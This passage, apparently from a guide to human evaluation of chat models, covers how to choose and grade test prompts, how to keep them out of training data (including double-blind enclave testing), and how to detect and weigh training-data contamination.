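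The researchers tried two measures of difference, KL divergence and cross-entropy, on prompts from five datasets. The results for the top 20% of prompts depended on which models they compared. Choosing prompts by KL divergence produced 54.6% fewer ties than random selection with two sizes of Google's Flan-T5, and 22.4% fewer with two sizes of another model, Dolly. When they compared Flan-T5 with Dolly, cross-entropy reduced ties by 9.9%, while KL divergence increased them slightly. Models from different families give more distinct answers, so there are fewer ties to avoid.

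The method is therefore most useful to a developer comparing two versions of one model. For both Flan-T5 and Dolly, after 30% of the judgements, a random order gave the wrong winner and the sorted order gave the right one. But the method requires the models' word probabilities, which an outsider often can't get for a commercial model.

Selecting the prompts on which the models' answers differ most also changes what the result means. Suppose that on 100 ordinary prompts, model A wins 20, ties 70 and loses 10, for a net win margin of +10 points. The evaluator picks the 20 prompts with the most different answers, and A wins 12, ties 2 and loses 6, for a margin of +30 points. The evaluator has identified the better model with a fifth of the judgements, but the apparent difference has tripled because the selection leaves out most of the prompts on which users would notice no difference. Boubdir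 and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend the method for deciding what to judge first, not for removing prompts from the set.

Judging a random sample of the remaining prompts can correct the figure. In the example, A won 8, tied 68 and lost 4 of the other 80. If raters judge a random 20 of those and each verdict counts four times, the estimate will average +10 points, the same as for the full set. That takes 40 judgements in total instead of 100.

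Later work suggests smaller savings in judgements when more models are compared. Zouhar and colleagues tested several ways of choosing translations for people to judge, including by how much automatic scores varied between models, how much the texts differed, and difficulty estimated with item response theory. Choosing texts on which the models' translations differed most worked best. This method needed roughly 70% as many judgements as random selection to produce about the same ranking.

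They also trained a model to predict from the source text alone how useful an item would be, so that organisers could choose items before any system had translated them. This works only for texts similar to the training data. For a new kind of chat prompt, it is still safer to try the prompt on some models.

### Setting the levels

The evaluator should begin with written definitions for each category, because a rule that works for letters won't work for code. Each level needs at least one example, and borderline examples are the most useful. For writing prompts, the definitions might be:

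| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | One requirement | Write a thank-you note to my neighbour. |
| Medium | Two or three requirements that are easy to meet together | Write a short, polite email asking my landlord for my deposit back. |
| Hard | Four or more requirements, or any two that conflict | In under 80 words, tell my landlord I will go to court over the deposit, without spoiling the reference I need from him. |

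Two people then label every prompt independently, without seeing the writer's label or any model's answer. They can discuss a few disagreements, but if they keep disagreeing about the same kind of prompt, the definition needs rewriting, and they should label that group again.

The evaluator then runs a pilot to check whether the difficulty labels predict how often models fail. They take 20 prompts from each level of a category and give them to four models that are neither in the comparison nor related to the models in it. One person could check the resulting 240 answers in 12 hours at three minutes each, the pace of the raters in *HREF*. If the models fail 5% of easy prompts, 20% of medium ones and 50% of hard ones, the level definitions work. If they fail medium and hard prompts equally often, the number of requirements is a poor measure of difficulty in that category, and the evaluator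 should try another rule.

If all four models fail a prompt, someone should reread it, because it may contain a mistake. Prompts that all four pass can stay if the set is meant to include ordinary requests.

The shares of easy, medium and hard prompts should be the same in every category, or at least known and corrected for. Suppose 80 of 100 coding prompts are hard and 20 are easy, while 20 of 100 writing prompts are hard and 80 are easy. Model A has a margin of +20 points on all coding prompts and −10 on all writing prompts, whatever their level. Its margin on hard prompts is then

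0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−10) = +14 points,

and on easy prompts it is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−10) = −4 points. A report would show A doing better as prompts get harder, although difficulty made no difference at all. With equal shares of hard prompts in both categories, A's margin would be +5 points at each level.

The evaluator should repeat the pilot regularly, perhaps every six months, with newer models. If these models fail only 5% of the hard prompts, the evaluator should write harder ones. Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will trigger a revision, which also stops a developer from replacing prompts just because its model did badly on them.

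Prompts in the old version of the set should keep their original labels, for the same reason that category weights should stay fixed. Running one pair of models on both versions shows how much of a change in results comes from the new prompts.

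## Keeping the prompts out of training

Writing and labelling several hundred prompts can take weeks, so most evaluators want to use them more than once. Reuse works only if the prompts stay out of the models' training data and developers don't learn enough from the results to tune a model to the test. Preventing leaks matters because outsiders can seldom search a company's training data for the prompts afterwards.

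### How prompts get out

Publication is the most obvious way for prompts to get into training data. When developers gather text from the web, they can unintentionally include even a set of prompts from a paper's appendix.

Prompts copied from the web carry the same risk even if the evaluator never publishes the list. LIMA's 70 Reddit prompts were the titles of highly upvoted posts, which anyone collecting web text could have copied along with the replies. Zhou and colleagues could keep those posts out of their own 1,000 training examples, but they had no control over the training data of GPT-4 and the other models LIMA was compared with.

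Test prompts can also reach training data through the people who write them. A freelancer who writes test prompts for an evaluator in March may write training prompts for a developer in April, and a company that sells such work may have both as clients. Even if nobody copies a file, someone who has written one good prompt about a landlord will probably write another like it.

Test prompts can also get into training data through the developer's logs. To test a model that only its developer can run, the evaluator has to send it the prompts, usually through the developer's programming interface. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that the model's owner then has every prompt in readable form. OpenAI, for example, trained InstructGPT partly on what customers typed into its Playground page, where it notified them that this could happen. An evaluator who tried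 out a test there could have added it to the training data.

Other companies may handle the prompts on their way to the model. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign in which HD Moore sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets, then waited to see whether anybody would try to use them. The campaign revealed a breach or misuse, and OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many providers, disconnected three of them. A similar risk arises when a model judges the answers, because its developer receives both the prompts and the answers, or when a rater pastes a difficult prompt into a chatbot for help.

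A developer can also tune a model to a test without seeing the prompts. Suppose it submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true win rate of 50% against a rival, and raters compare each version with the rival on the same 300 prompts, without ties. Chance typically moves the measured win rate by about 3 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 55% on average. If the versions do differ, picking the winner also tunes the product to these raters and prompts, as with private testing on Arena.

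### Three meanings of held-out

To keep training and test prompts separate, LIMA used different writers for each. Group A wrote the training and development prompts, and Group B wrote the test prompts. According to a footnote, contact between the groups left "shared priors" that are visible in the data, meaning that the writers had some of the same ideas about what a prompt should be. Most of the test prompts examined in the paper also resembled a training example in format.

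Whether those prompts were held out depends on what had to be new to the model.

| What has to be new | When the deposit email would not qualify | LIMA's test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The text | The training data contains this request or a close paraphrase | Kept apart from the fine-tuning examples, though the Reddit posts were public |
| The task type | The training data contains other polite complaints | Mostly familiar |
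| The writer | The person who wrote it also wrote training prompts | Different people, but in close contact |

Test prompts with new text guard against rewarding a model for repeating an answer from training. Prompts from new writers guard against rewarding it for adapting to a few people's phrasing and interests, which matters because most of a product's users won't have written any of its training prompts. New task types test whether the model can do things it wasn't trained to do.

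Training on a task type can have a large effect even when no test prompt appears in the data. LIMA could hold a coherent conversation without any multi-turn examples in its training set, but adding 30 handwritten conversations made it much better at this. Such training doesn't guarantee success, though. LIMA was trained on 13 examples of how to handle toxic or malicious requests, but it responded safely to only 6 of the 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

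For choosing between two chat products, it is enough to test on new prompts from new writers, even if the task types are familiar from training. Users mostly send familiar kinds of requests, so a developer who trains on complaint letters improves the product for people who need to write one. New task types are necessary when the claim is about generalisation, as it was for LIMA, where the few prompts of unfamiliar types are better evidence than the full set of 300. If an evaluator describes a test set only as "held-out", readers can't tell which of these claims it supports.

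### Splitting a log by customer

When the prompts come from a usage log, the easiest way to get a test set is to pick some of them at random and train on the rest. But the same customer then usually has prompts on both sides. Suppose 10% of prompts go to the test and 90% to training. If a customer sent two prompts and one is in the test, there is a 90% chance that the other is in training. If the customer sent six, which is about the average in one of InstructGPT's training sets, the chance that at least one of the other five is in training is

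1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999%.

This matters because customers reuse their prompts. One example in the InstructGPT paper is a request for a Facebook advert aimed at parents, with a gap for the product description. A shop might send that request 28 times with different products. A random split would put about 25 of those requests in the training set and three in the test set, so the model would be tested on a shop it had already practised writing for many times.

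Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this by putting all of a customer's prompts on the same side of the split. They describe splitting the data by user in the paper's main text, but by organisation in an appendix. Splitting by organisation is safer because two colleagues at the shop may share the same template. The final test set had 3,196 prompts, an average of 1.81 per customer, so about 1,770 customers contributed and a typical customer had little influence.

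Removing duplicates also helped, but the method was rough. Checking for a shared opening catches prompts made from a template whose blank comes at the end, but it would miss those from a template that begins with the product's name, or a copy with "Please" added at the start. Splitting by customer doesn't help when two customers independently ask for the same thing. If the request is common, that overlap is arguably part of what the test should measure.

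The same rule is useful for commissioned prompts. If one writer produces ten variations on a dispute with a landlord, all ten should go into the same set, either the test set or the one developers use for practice.

### Safeguards and their limits

An access list records who may open the prompt file. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI tests, strictly limits access to the prompts for AILuminate, its test of how models respond to hazardous requests. Outside suppliers wrote the prompts under non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share them broadly even with the working groups that defined the hazards. In a human evaluation, however, the raters have to read the prompts. Giving each rater only 50 of the 500 prompts limits how many any one person could leak, but raters may still remember the ones they read.

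With a separate development set, developers can make everyday decisions without using the test prompts. The LIMA team saved several versions of the model during training and had to choose one. An automatic measure of how well each version predicted text was a poor guide to the quality of its answers, so the team chose by hand, using Group A's 50 development prompts. Because Group A also wrote training prompts, this method could favour a version that was good at Group A's kind of request.

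Developers also need discipline to avoid using the test set to guide training. The LIMA team later used their test prompts to compare training data from different sources, with ChatGPT grading the answers. This is harmless as a study of training data, but if a developer used such results to choose the data for its next model, the test set would become another development set.

Under a no-retention agreement, the company that runs the model promises not to store the prompts. Such agreements have long been normal for outside tests of commercial models, but the evaluator has to trust the company, and even a well-meaning company can make a mistake. The risk grows with the number of companies. If each of ten companies has a 5% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The evaluator can avoid the problem with models whose weights are downloadable by running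 them on its own computers.

Marker strings protect against accidental collection from the web. The evaluator puts the same long, random string in every file that contains prompts, so that developers can discard any document containing it. This works only if developers cooperate. It also fails when somebody quotes a single prompt in a blog post without the string, and it doesn't protect prompts that are logged when the evaluator sends them to a model, because the evaluator wouldn't send the string with them.

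The evaluator can also date each prompt and use only those written after the models' training data was collected. A question about last week's election result can't have been in data collected last year. But most chat requests don't depend on the news. The deposit email would be much the same in any year, and changing its date doesn't make the task new. Developers also update their models, so a prompt that was new in January may be in the training data by June.

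These measures slow leaks more than they stop them, which is why evaluators retire and replace prompts. AILuminate has 24,000 human-written prompts, and MLCommons built it with reserve sets that it could rotate. MLCommons (2026) reports that AILuminate had the highest overall score in an assessment of 26 benchmarks, but still expects it to degrade over time.

It is best to write the reserve at the same time as the main set, because prompts written two years later may be harder or easier, and a change in scores could then come from the prompts rather than the models. An evaluator who wants to use 500 prompts a year for five years could write 2,500 at the start and randomly divide each stratum into five batches, keeping variations on the same idea together. This takes a lot of work up front, and some of the prompts will seem dated by the fifth year.

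Finally, the evaluator can limit the number of test runs. In the earlier example with 300 prompts, the best of three equally good versions would score about 52% on average, compared with 55% for the best of 20. Giving developers only the total score, not the result for each prompt, leaves them less to tune against. But they also learn less about what to fix, so the limit works best when they have a good development set.

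An evaluator with little money should probably start with new prompts from people who don't write training data, a separate development set and one test run per release. These measures cost little and don't depend on a developer's promise, but none of them prevents the developer of a commercial model from logging the prompts during testing and training on them later.

### Testing a model without showing its owner the prompts

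In August 2026, Google and several partners announced a technical way to test a model without showing its developer the prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on reserve prompts from AILuminate that no model had processed before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

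Both sides put their secrets into an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The process works like this:

1. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the enclave's software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The chip signs it with a key based on secret numbers that the manufacturer built in.
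3. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it agreed to.
4. The model's owner sends in the weights, and the evaluator sends in the prompts, both encrypted.
5. Once both sides have approved the code, the model answers the prompts inside the enclave. The answers go only to whoever the two sides chose beforehand.

In this case the responses went to AVERI, whose staff decrypted and graded them. Google did not see the responses either, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an account by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software for managing the exchange.

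The code for running a commercial model is also secret, and code that AVERI couldn't read might copy the prompts out of the enclave. The plan was to let each side black out parts of its code if a program confirmed that those parts used only operations from an approved list. For instance, adding two tables of numbers would be on the list because it can't send anything over a network.

The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source operations would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code went unchecked, which AVERI knowingly accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its fingerprint. Google's own services signed and verified the report on the software.

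Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave is safe if the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. Here the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. The enclave was still better than a no-retention agreement, because prompts in an ordinary log can get into training data through carelessness, whereas Google would probably have had to tamper with its own system to read the prompts in the enclave.

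The team cites a published estimate that the encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort. The model ran on a single chip, and the team has not yet extended the method to the largest models, which need many. Still, the work has progressed considerably since the first trial in 2024, when Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side had a secret to lose.

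According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report on the Gemini model and nobody published a score, so the public learned nothing about how safe the model is. If AVERI repeated the test with every new version, the reports could help Google tune its models to the prompts without seeing them. An enclave therefore doesn't remove the need to limit test runs and replace prompts.

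### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

A secret prompt set is hard for outsiders to check. Guo, Xie and colleagues make this objection to hidden tests in general in *League of LLMs* (2025), and add that a fixed set can leak anyway. Instead of using a fixed set, they had eight models take turns writing a question for the other seven to answer. The models then graded one another's answers, and the whole process was open to inspection.

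This method removes the need for secrecy, but it lets the models being compared decide what the test contains and which models do well. OpenAI's models scored answers from their own family 9 points higher. The method also suits mathematics and programming, which the team tested, better than requests such as making a cover letter warmer. For a human evaluation, it makes more sense to keep the prompts secret for a while and publish as much of the rest as possible.

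The usual compromise is to release some of the prompts and keep the rest private. Google DeepMind (2025) did this with FACTS, its factual accuracy tests, publishing 3,513 examples. The overall FACTS score averages accuracy on the public and private parts. Reporting the two separately would be more useful, because a model that scores 80% on the public part and 60% on the private part gets the same 70% overall as one that scores 70% on both. Only the first result suggests that the model may have trained on the public examples.

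The evaluator should choose the sample at random within each stratum, because a hand-picked sample will tend to contain the best prompts. Twenty prompts per category would be enough for readers to notice vague wording or a "hard" label on an easy request. The evaluator should then remove these prompts from the test and explain how the remaining ones were chosen, who judged the answers and how ties were counted. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), government evaluators also recommend giving outsiders enough information to understand and trust the results.

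Other people can check an evaluation much more thoroughly if the evaluator publishes the whole prompt set after retiring it. If the evaluator also publishes the models' answers and the raters' verdicts, they can judge the same pairs again, look for badly written prompts and recalculate the results with different weights. Developers can train on the prompts once they are public, so the evaluator has to finish any comparison between old and new models on that set before publishing it.

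An evaluator can let readers check that no awkward prompts were dropped before publication by posting a hash of the prompt file, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, before the first test. The hash reveals none of the prompts. Once the file is published, anyone can calculate its hash and see whether the two match. A match shows that nobody changed the prompts after seeing the results, but not that the prompts were any good.

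Some prompts should stay private even after they are retired. AILuminate includes requests about chemical and biological weapons, and prompts from real customers may contain names, addresses or medical details. The evaluator can let a few outside researchers read these prompts under a confidentiality agreement and publish what they find.

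## Checking for overlap with training data

Prompts can leak despite these precautions, so evaluators also need ways to find out whether a model has trained on them. A developer can run an overlap check, which searches its training data for the test prompts. Outsiders usually have access only to the model, so they have to infer from its behaviour whether the prompts were in the data.

### Matching sequences of words

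The simplest overlap check looks for a sequence of words that appears in both a test prompt and the training data. OpenAI used 13-word sequences for GPT-3 (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The deposit prompt, "My landlord is keeping my deposit over a scuffed wall. Write a short, polite email asking for it back", has 19 words, so it contains 19 − 13 + 1 = 7 such sequences. A program lowercases the text, removes the punctuation and searches the training data for each sequence. One match is enough to flag the prompt.

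OpenAI used this method to clean the data before training. It deleted each matching sequence along with a 200-character window around it, and threw out any document that these cuts split into more than ten pieces. It ignored sequences found in more than ten documents, because most of them were stock phrases or legal boilerplate. That exception would be risky for chat prompts, since a popular request can appear in thousands of chat logs, and the program would then ignore it.

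A 13-word check also can't detect copies of prompts shorter than 13 words. "Write a short, polite email asking my landlord for my deposit back" has 12 words, so it passes even if the training data contains an exact copy. When OpenAI later measured the remaining overlap, it looked for matches of between 8 and 13 words, depending on the length of the shorter examples in each test. A seven-word prompt such as "Write a thank-you note to my neighbour" would still have been too short.

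An evaluator can search the training data for the full text of a short prompt, but a match may be a coincidence. Many people have probably asked for a thank-you note in the same words as a test prompt without having seen the test. *Latxa* (2024), which describes a language model for Basque, reported overlap at several sequence lengths for this reason. The percentages were highest for the shortest sequences, which are often common phrases, and mostly fell close to zero for longer ones.

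Later checks measure how much of a prompt matches, so that one shared phrase isn't enough to flag it.

| Check | Length of a match | When a prompt counts as overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, before training | 13 words | One match |
| GPT-3, after training | 8 to 13 words, depending on the test | One match |
| Llama 2 | At least 10 tokens, of which up to four later ones may differ | Under 20% of tokens matched is "clean", 80% or more is "dirty" |
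| Llama 3 | 8 tokens | The share of matched tokens reaches a threshold set for each test |
| Tulu 3 | 8 tokens | More than half of the tokens match the same training example |

Meta's check for Llama 2 allowed a few differences between matching passages so that it could still catch copies with small formatting changes. Searching all the training data took about seven hours on an estimated 1,500 processor cores, which a company that trains such models can afford.

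*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the fine-tuning of an openly documented model, requires all the matches to come from one training example. Otherwise a program could flag the deposit prompt because its first half appears in one document and its second half in an unrelated one. The team compared only the users' messages, since developers often replace the replies in a dataset with new ones from a model.

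Shorter sequences help detect overlap when someone has changed a detail. Suppose the training data contains "My landlord is keeping my deposit over a broken blind. Write a short, polite email asking for it back." This text shares one sequence of eight words and one of nine with the test prompt. A 13-word check finds no match, but an eight-word check matches 17 of the 19 words, or 89%.

Chat logs can overlap heavily with tests made of chat prompts. *Tulu 3* reports that 46.5% of the prompts in AlpacaEval, a test of chat models, overlapped with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations. A developer who trained on that collection without checking for overlap would have trained on nearly half of the test's prompts.

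### Matching by meaning

None of the checks in the table would flag this paraphrase: "My landlord won't return my deposit because of a scuffed wall. Write a brief, courteous email requesting it." It shares at most five consecutive words with the original.

A program can find paraphrases by comparing prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that Arena used to find prompts with similar meanings, but someone has to choose how similar two prompts must be to count as a match. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that no single threshold suited all the subjects in MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. A threshold of 0.8 worked for algebra but missed paraphrases in sociology, while 0.4 produced many false alarms in algebra.

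The *Tulu 3* team tried embeddings but went back to matching word sequences because they had trouble telling paraphrases from prompts that were merely similar. This is probably a particular problem for everyday requests, since a large chat log may contain hundreds of polite complaints to landlords.

A person can make that distinction by reading the closest matches, but this is slow. With 500 test prompts and the ten nearest training prompts for each, reading all 5,000 pairs would take about 21 hours at 15 seconds per pair. Yang and colleagues instead used GPT-4 to judge whether each of the nearest training examples was a reworded version of the test question. An evaluator with secret prompts should use a model that runs on their own computers, so that the check doesn't leak the prompts.

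To compare the methods, the team took 100 pairs of an MMLU question and its reworded version, and 100 random pairs. It scored each method with F1, which combines the share of true matches the method finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.5 on this test.

The table below applies the checks to the deposit prompt. The results for word sequences come from counting the words. The results for the other methods are predictions, with the range of F1 scores across Yang's three test subjects in brackets. The Spanish translation is "Mi casero se queda con mi fianza por una rozadura en la pared. Escribe un correo breve y educado para que me la devuelva." Yang's translations were into Chinese, so the scores for Spanish could be somewhat different.

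| Training data contains | 13-word sequence | 8-word sequences, over half the prompt | English embeddings | Multilingual embeddings | Model compares near matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Caught | Caught | Caught (0.98–1.00) | Caught (0.94–1.00) | Caught (1.00) |
| "Broken blind" version | Missed | Caught | Probably caught | Probably caught | Depends on the instructions |
| Paraphrase | Missed | Missed | Probably caught (0.81–0.99) | Unreliable (0.11–0.99) | Probably caught (0.94–0.97) |
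| Spanish translation | Missed | Missed | Probably missed (0–0.18) | Probably caught (0.94–1.00) | Probably caught (0.95–0.99) |

The comparing model did best overall, but it can judge only the pairs that the embedding search finds. If that search uses English embeddings, it may miss the Spanish version. Meta searched Llama 3's fine-tuning data only for exact matches with the test prompts, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Such a search would have found only the copy in the first row.

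The "broken blind" version is a new text that sets a familiar task, so whether it should count as contamination depends on what the evaluator means by held-out. Yang and colleagues found, but did not resolve, the same ambiguity in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems where a training problem and a test problem can differ only in their names and numbers.

Near copies of test problems can get into training data without anyone copying the test. An OpenAI model generated the programming exercises in CodeAlpaca, and Yang's method found that they included reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a coding test. Developers who generate chat prompts with a model should therefore check those prompts for overlap too.

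With a closed prompt set, even a simple search is awkward, because the evaluator doesn't want to hand over the prompts and the developer doesn't want to open its training data. They could compare hashes instead. The evaluator hashes every eight-word sequence in the prompts, and the developer does the same for its data. A match reveals a shared sequence, and the developer learns only sequences that its data already contained. This method can't find paraphrases, since changing one word in a sequence changes its whole hash.

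### Testing a model whose training data is closed

An evaluator without access to the training data can look for signs that a model has memorised the prompts. Likelihood tests use the probability that the model gives to each word. One such test, Min-K%, looks at the least likely words in a text, on the assumption that a model trained on the text will give even these a fairly high probability. The test is weaker for predictable prompts such as "Write a thank-you note to my neighbour", because any model will give their words a high probability, whether or not it trained on them.

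In a completion test, evaluators give the model the beginning of a text and check whether it continues with the original wording. A match doesn't prove that the model trained on the text, because the rest may be easy to guess. The test can also miss overlap, because a model that trained on a paraphrase wouldn't reproduce the original.

Order tests compare the probability a model assigns to a whole test file in its published order with the probabilities it assigns to shuffled versions. If the model has not trained on the file, the published order has a 1% chance of scoring higher than all of 99 random shuffles. The test assumes that the published order was random and that any training on the file used it in one piece. If prompts reached the developer one at a time through its logs, in a different order for each test, the model has no order to memorise.

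In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) tested a newer approach that measures how extra context affects a model's predictions. The model predicts individual words of a document twice, once from the preceding text alone and once with extracts from three similar documents added before that text. The extracts usually help with a new document because they show the model the style and vocabulary, but they tend to interfere with a memorised one. In a 2025 patent that a small model had not trained on, the extracts corrected 10 predictions and spoiled one. In a text about patents that was in its training data, they corrected two and spoiled 11.

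The team compared this test with others on 11 open models whose training data is known. In the table, AUC is the chance that a collection from the training data gets a more suspicious score than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the share of training collections that each test detected while wrongly flagging 5% of the collections from outside the training data.

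| Test | Needs word probabilities | AUC | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | Yes | 0.585 | 12% |
| Min-K% | Yes | 0.599 | 13% |
| Likelihood adjusted for how far the text can be compressed | Yes | 0.759 | 15% |
| Completion | No | 0.732 | Not reported |
| Context, using probabilities (CoDeC) | Yes | 0.961 | 70% |
| Context, using single predicted words (Lau's method) | No | 0.952 | 89% |

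Lau's method needs only the model's output, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. Testing 16 words in each of 100 documents, with and without the extracts, takes 3,200 requests. The signal mostly persisted after fine-tuning, although the AUC for one model, OLMo 7B, fell from 0.910 to 0.859.

These results may overstate how well the context tests work, because the unseen collections were all newer than the models' training data and a test could partly be detecting the age of the text. Lau and colleagues reply that a difference in subject or date doesn't easily explain why helpful extracts would make predictions worse. They describe their own audits of commercial models as mainly exploratory.

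Human evaluation raises two further problems. The context test assesses whole collections, and tests of single documents perform near chance on pretraining data, so an evaluator can't rely on either to identify which prompts to replace. Chat prompts are also very short. The completion test in Lau's comparison supplied 50 tokens and scored the next 50, but the entire deposit prompt is 19 words long.

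### Comparing old prompts with new ones

An evaluator can also write new prompts that match the old ones in category and difficulty. If a model does much better on the old prompts, it may have trained on them. This comparison requires no access to the model's probabilities, and it measures how much the score has risen, which is what the evaluator cares about. But it assumes that the new prompts are as hard as the old ones.

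*CoEval* (2026) shows how to relax that assumption. The researchers trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions, then tested it on those questions and 100 new ones. It got 100% of the old questions right and 74% of the new ones, a gap of 26 points. Before that training, the gap was about 10 points, probably because the new questions were harder. Subtracting this earlier gap leaves 16 points due to memorisation. With so few questions, the standard error is about 7 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

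The same comparison works with human raters. Suppose model A beats model B on 58% of 300 old prompts and 52% of 300 new ones. Both models answer every prompt, so a general change in difficulty matters less. But the 6-point gap has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could easily explain it. If both models trained on the old prompts and gained equally, the win rate wouldn't reveal it.

Rewording old prompts takes less work than writing new ones, but a developer may have trained on reworded versions. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Comparing scores on original and paraphrased questions exposed most of the models trained on the originals but none of those trained on the paraphrases. Newly written questions did expose the models trained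 on paraphrases, which scored 33 points higher on the paraphrases than on the new questions.

### When a test finds nothing

A test that finds no contamination may simply be too weak to detect it. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest share of contaminated prompts that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

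smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of prompts. The test gives each prompt a score, and e is the difference between the average scores of prompts inside and outside the training data, measured in standard deviations. If e is 0.5 and there are 300 prompts, the smallest detectable share is 2.486 / (0.5 × 17.3) = 29%, or about 86 prompts. If a developer had trained on 50 of the 300, the test would probably not detect it. Detecting a share of 5% would take nearly 10,000 prompts.

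The formula is only a rough guide. In the team's trials, sample sizes calculated this way missed their target in all nine settings that had passed the validity checks. Estimating e also requires some prompts known to be in the training data and similar ones known not to be, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model. They can still try several plausible values of e to see whether the test had a realistic chance of detecting a small leak.

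Existing tests for overlap are often wrong. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues (2026) in which only 201 of 335 audit results (60%) were correct. A test that finds no overlap is therefore weak evidence that a prompt set is clean, and a positive result is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove overlap.

### How much contamination changes the results

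Training on test questions can raise scores substantially, even when the questions are reworded. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on reworded test questions, and its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. The MMLU training went through the questions 16 times, far more exposure than an accidental copy on the web would usually give.

Accidental overlap has had smaller and less predictable effects. OpenAI flagged more than half the examples in a quarter of GPT-3's tests, yet most scores barely changed when it removed them. Many flags were harmless. In three reading tests, over 90% of the examples were flagged, but in every match the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage and not the questions or answers. Similarly, a chat prompt that asks for a summary of a news article could be flagged only because the training data contains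 the article.

Meta estimated how much contamination raised Llama 3's scores by comparing its score on each full test with its score on the clean part. It counted 85% of the examples in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, as contaminated and estimated a gain of 14 to 15 points. For Natural Questions, the figures were 52% and less than 2 points. These estimates are probably too high, because Meta chose the threshold for each test that produced the largest significant gain.

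The clean part may also be harder for reasons unrelated to training. GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean part of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The score of a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, dropped by a similar amount, so OpenAI suspected that the flagged questions were just easier.

Training on a public test may raise a model's score without raising its rank, since every model may have trained on the same test. Xiao and Cheng examined this using existing results from 47 public models on 3,691 questions from four tests. They ranked the models once by their answers to the original questions and once by their answers to paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

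The researchers then added the deliberately contaminated models to the GSM8K ranking. When paraphrases replaced the original questions, one of these models fell 17 places and another fell 10, while a model trained only on legitimate data rose two. The method can therefore detect a serious distortion. In a simulation that gave half the models an advantage on half the questions, the ranking didn't change much until the advantage reached about 16 points. Among the public models, 95% of the measured advantages were 3.5 points or less.

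Paraphrasing can't reveal contamination that all the models share equally, so the study doesn't show that the scores themselves were accurate. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and the deliberately contaminated ones were all small versions of Llama 2. Xiao and Cheng warn that developers can evade this kind of test by training on paraphrases, and that reinforcement learning may hide memorisation in reasoning models.

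All of these results come from tests with an answer key, where a model that memorises "corned beef" gets the point and one that memorises "corked beef" does not. When people rate the responses instead, they can like many different answers to the same prompt, such as a request for an email to a landlord. Memorising a good email would help most on prompts where other models write bad ones. On an easy prompt, raters would probably prefer the memorised email only slightly, or call a tie.

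Rankings from a closed prompt set could nevertheless be more vulnerable than those in Xiao and Cheng's study. Contamination changes rankings when it helps some models more than others. Any developer can collect a public test by accident, so the advantage tends to be spread across models, but if a closed set leaks through one company's logs, only that company's model benefits.

An evaluator can at least calculate the largest possible effect. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and A's developer has trained on 15 of 300 prompts. If A wins all 15 and half of the rest, its win rate is

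0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 50 = 52.5%.

A leak of that size can't explain a 60% win rate. But if the developer trained on 120 of the prompts, A could win all of those and half of the rest, for a win rate of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70%. The evaluator should then discard the result unless A also wins on the clean prompts.

### What to do with a flagged prompt

When a search finds overlap between a test prompt and the training data, someone should read the matching text before doing anything else. *SRPO* (2026), which describes a method for training reasoning models, searched for shared eight-token sequences and found three matches with MATH-500, a set of maths problems, but all three were common phrases such as "find the value of x such that". *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) flagged 275 of 1,324 hard maths problems (21%), but treated them as candidates for further review rather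 than confirmed contamination. For a chat prompt, the reviewer should check whether the training data contains the request itself and whether a good reply accompanies it.

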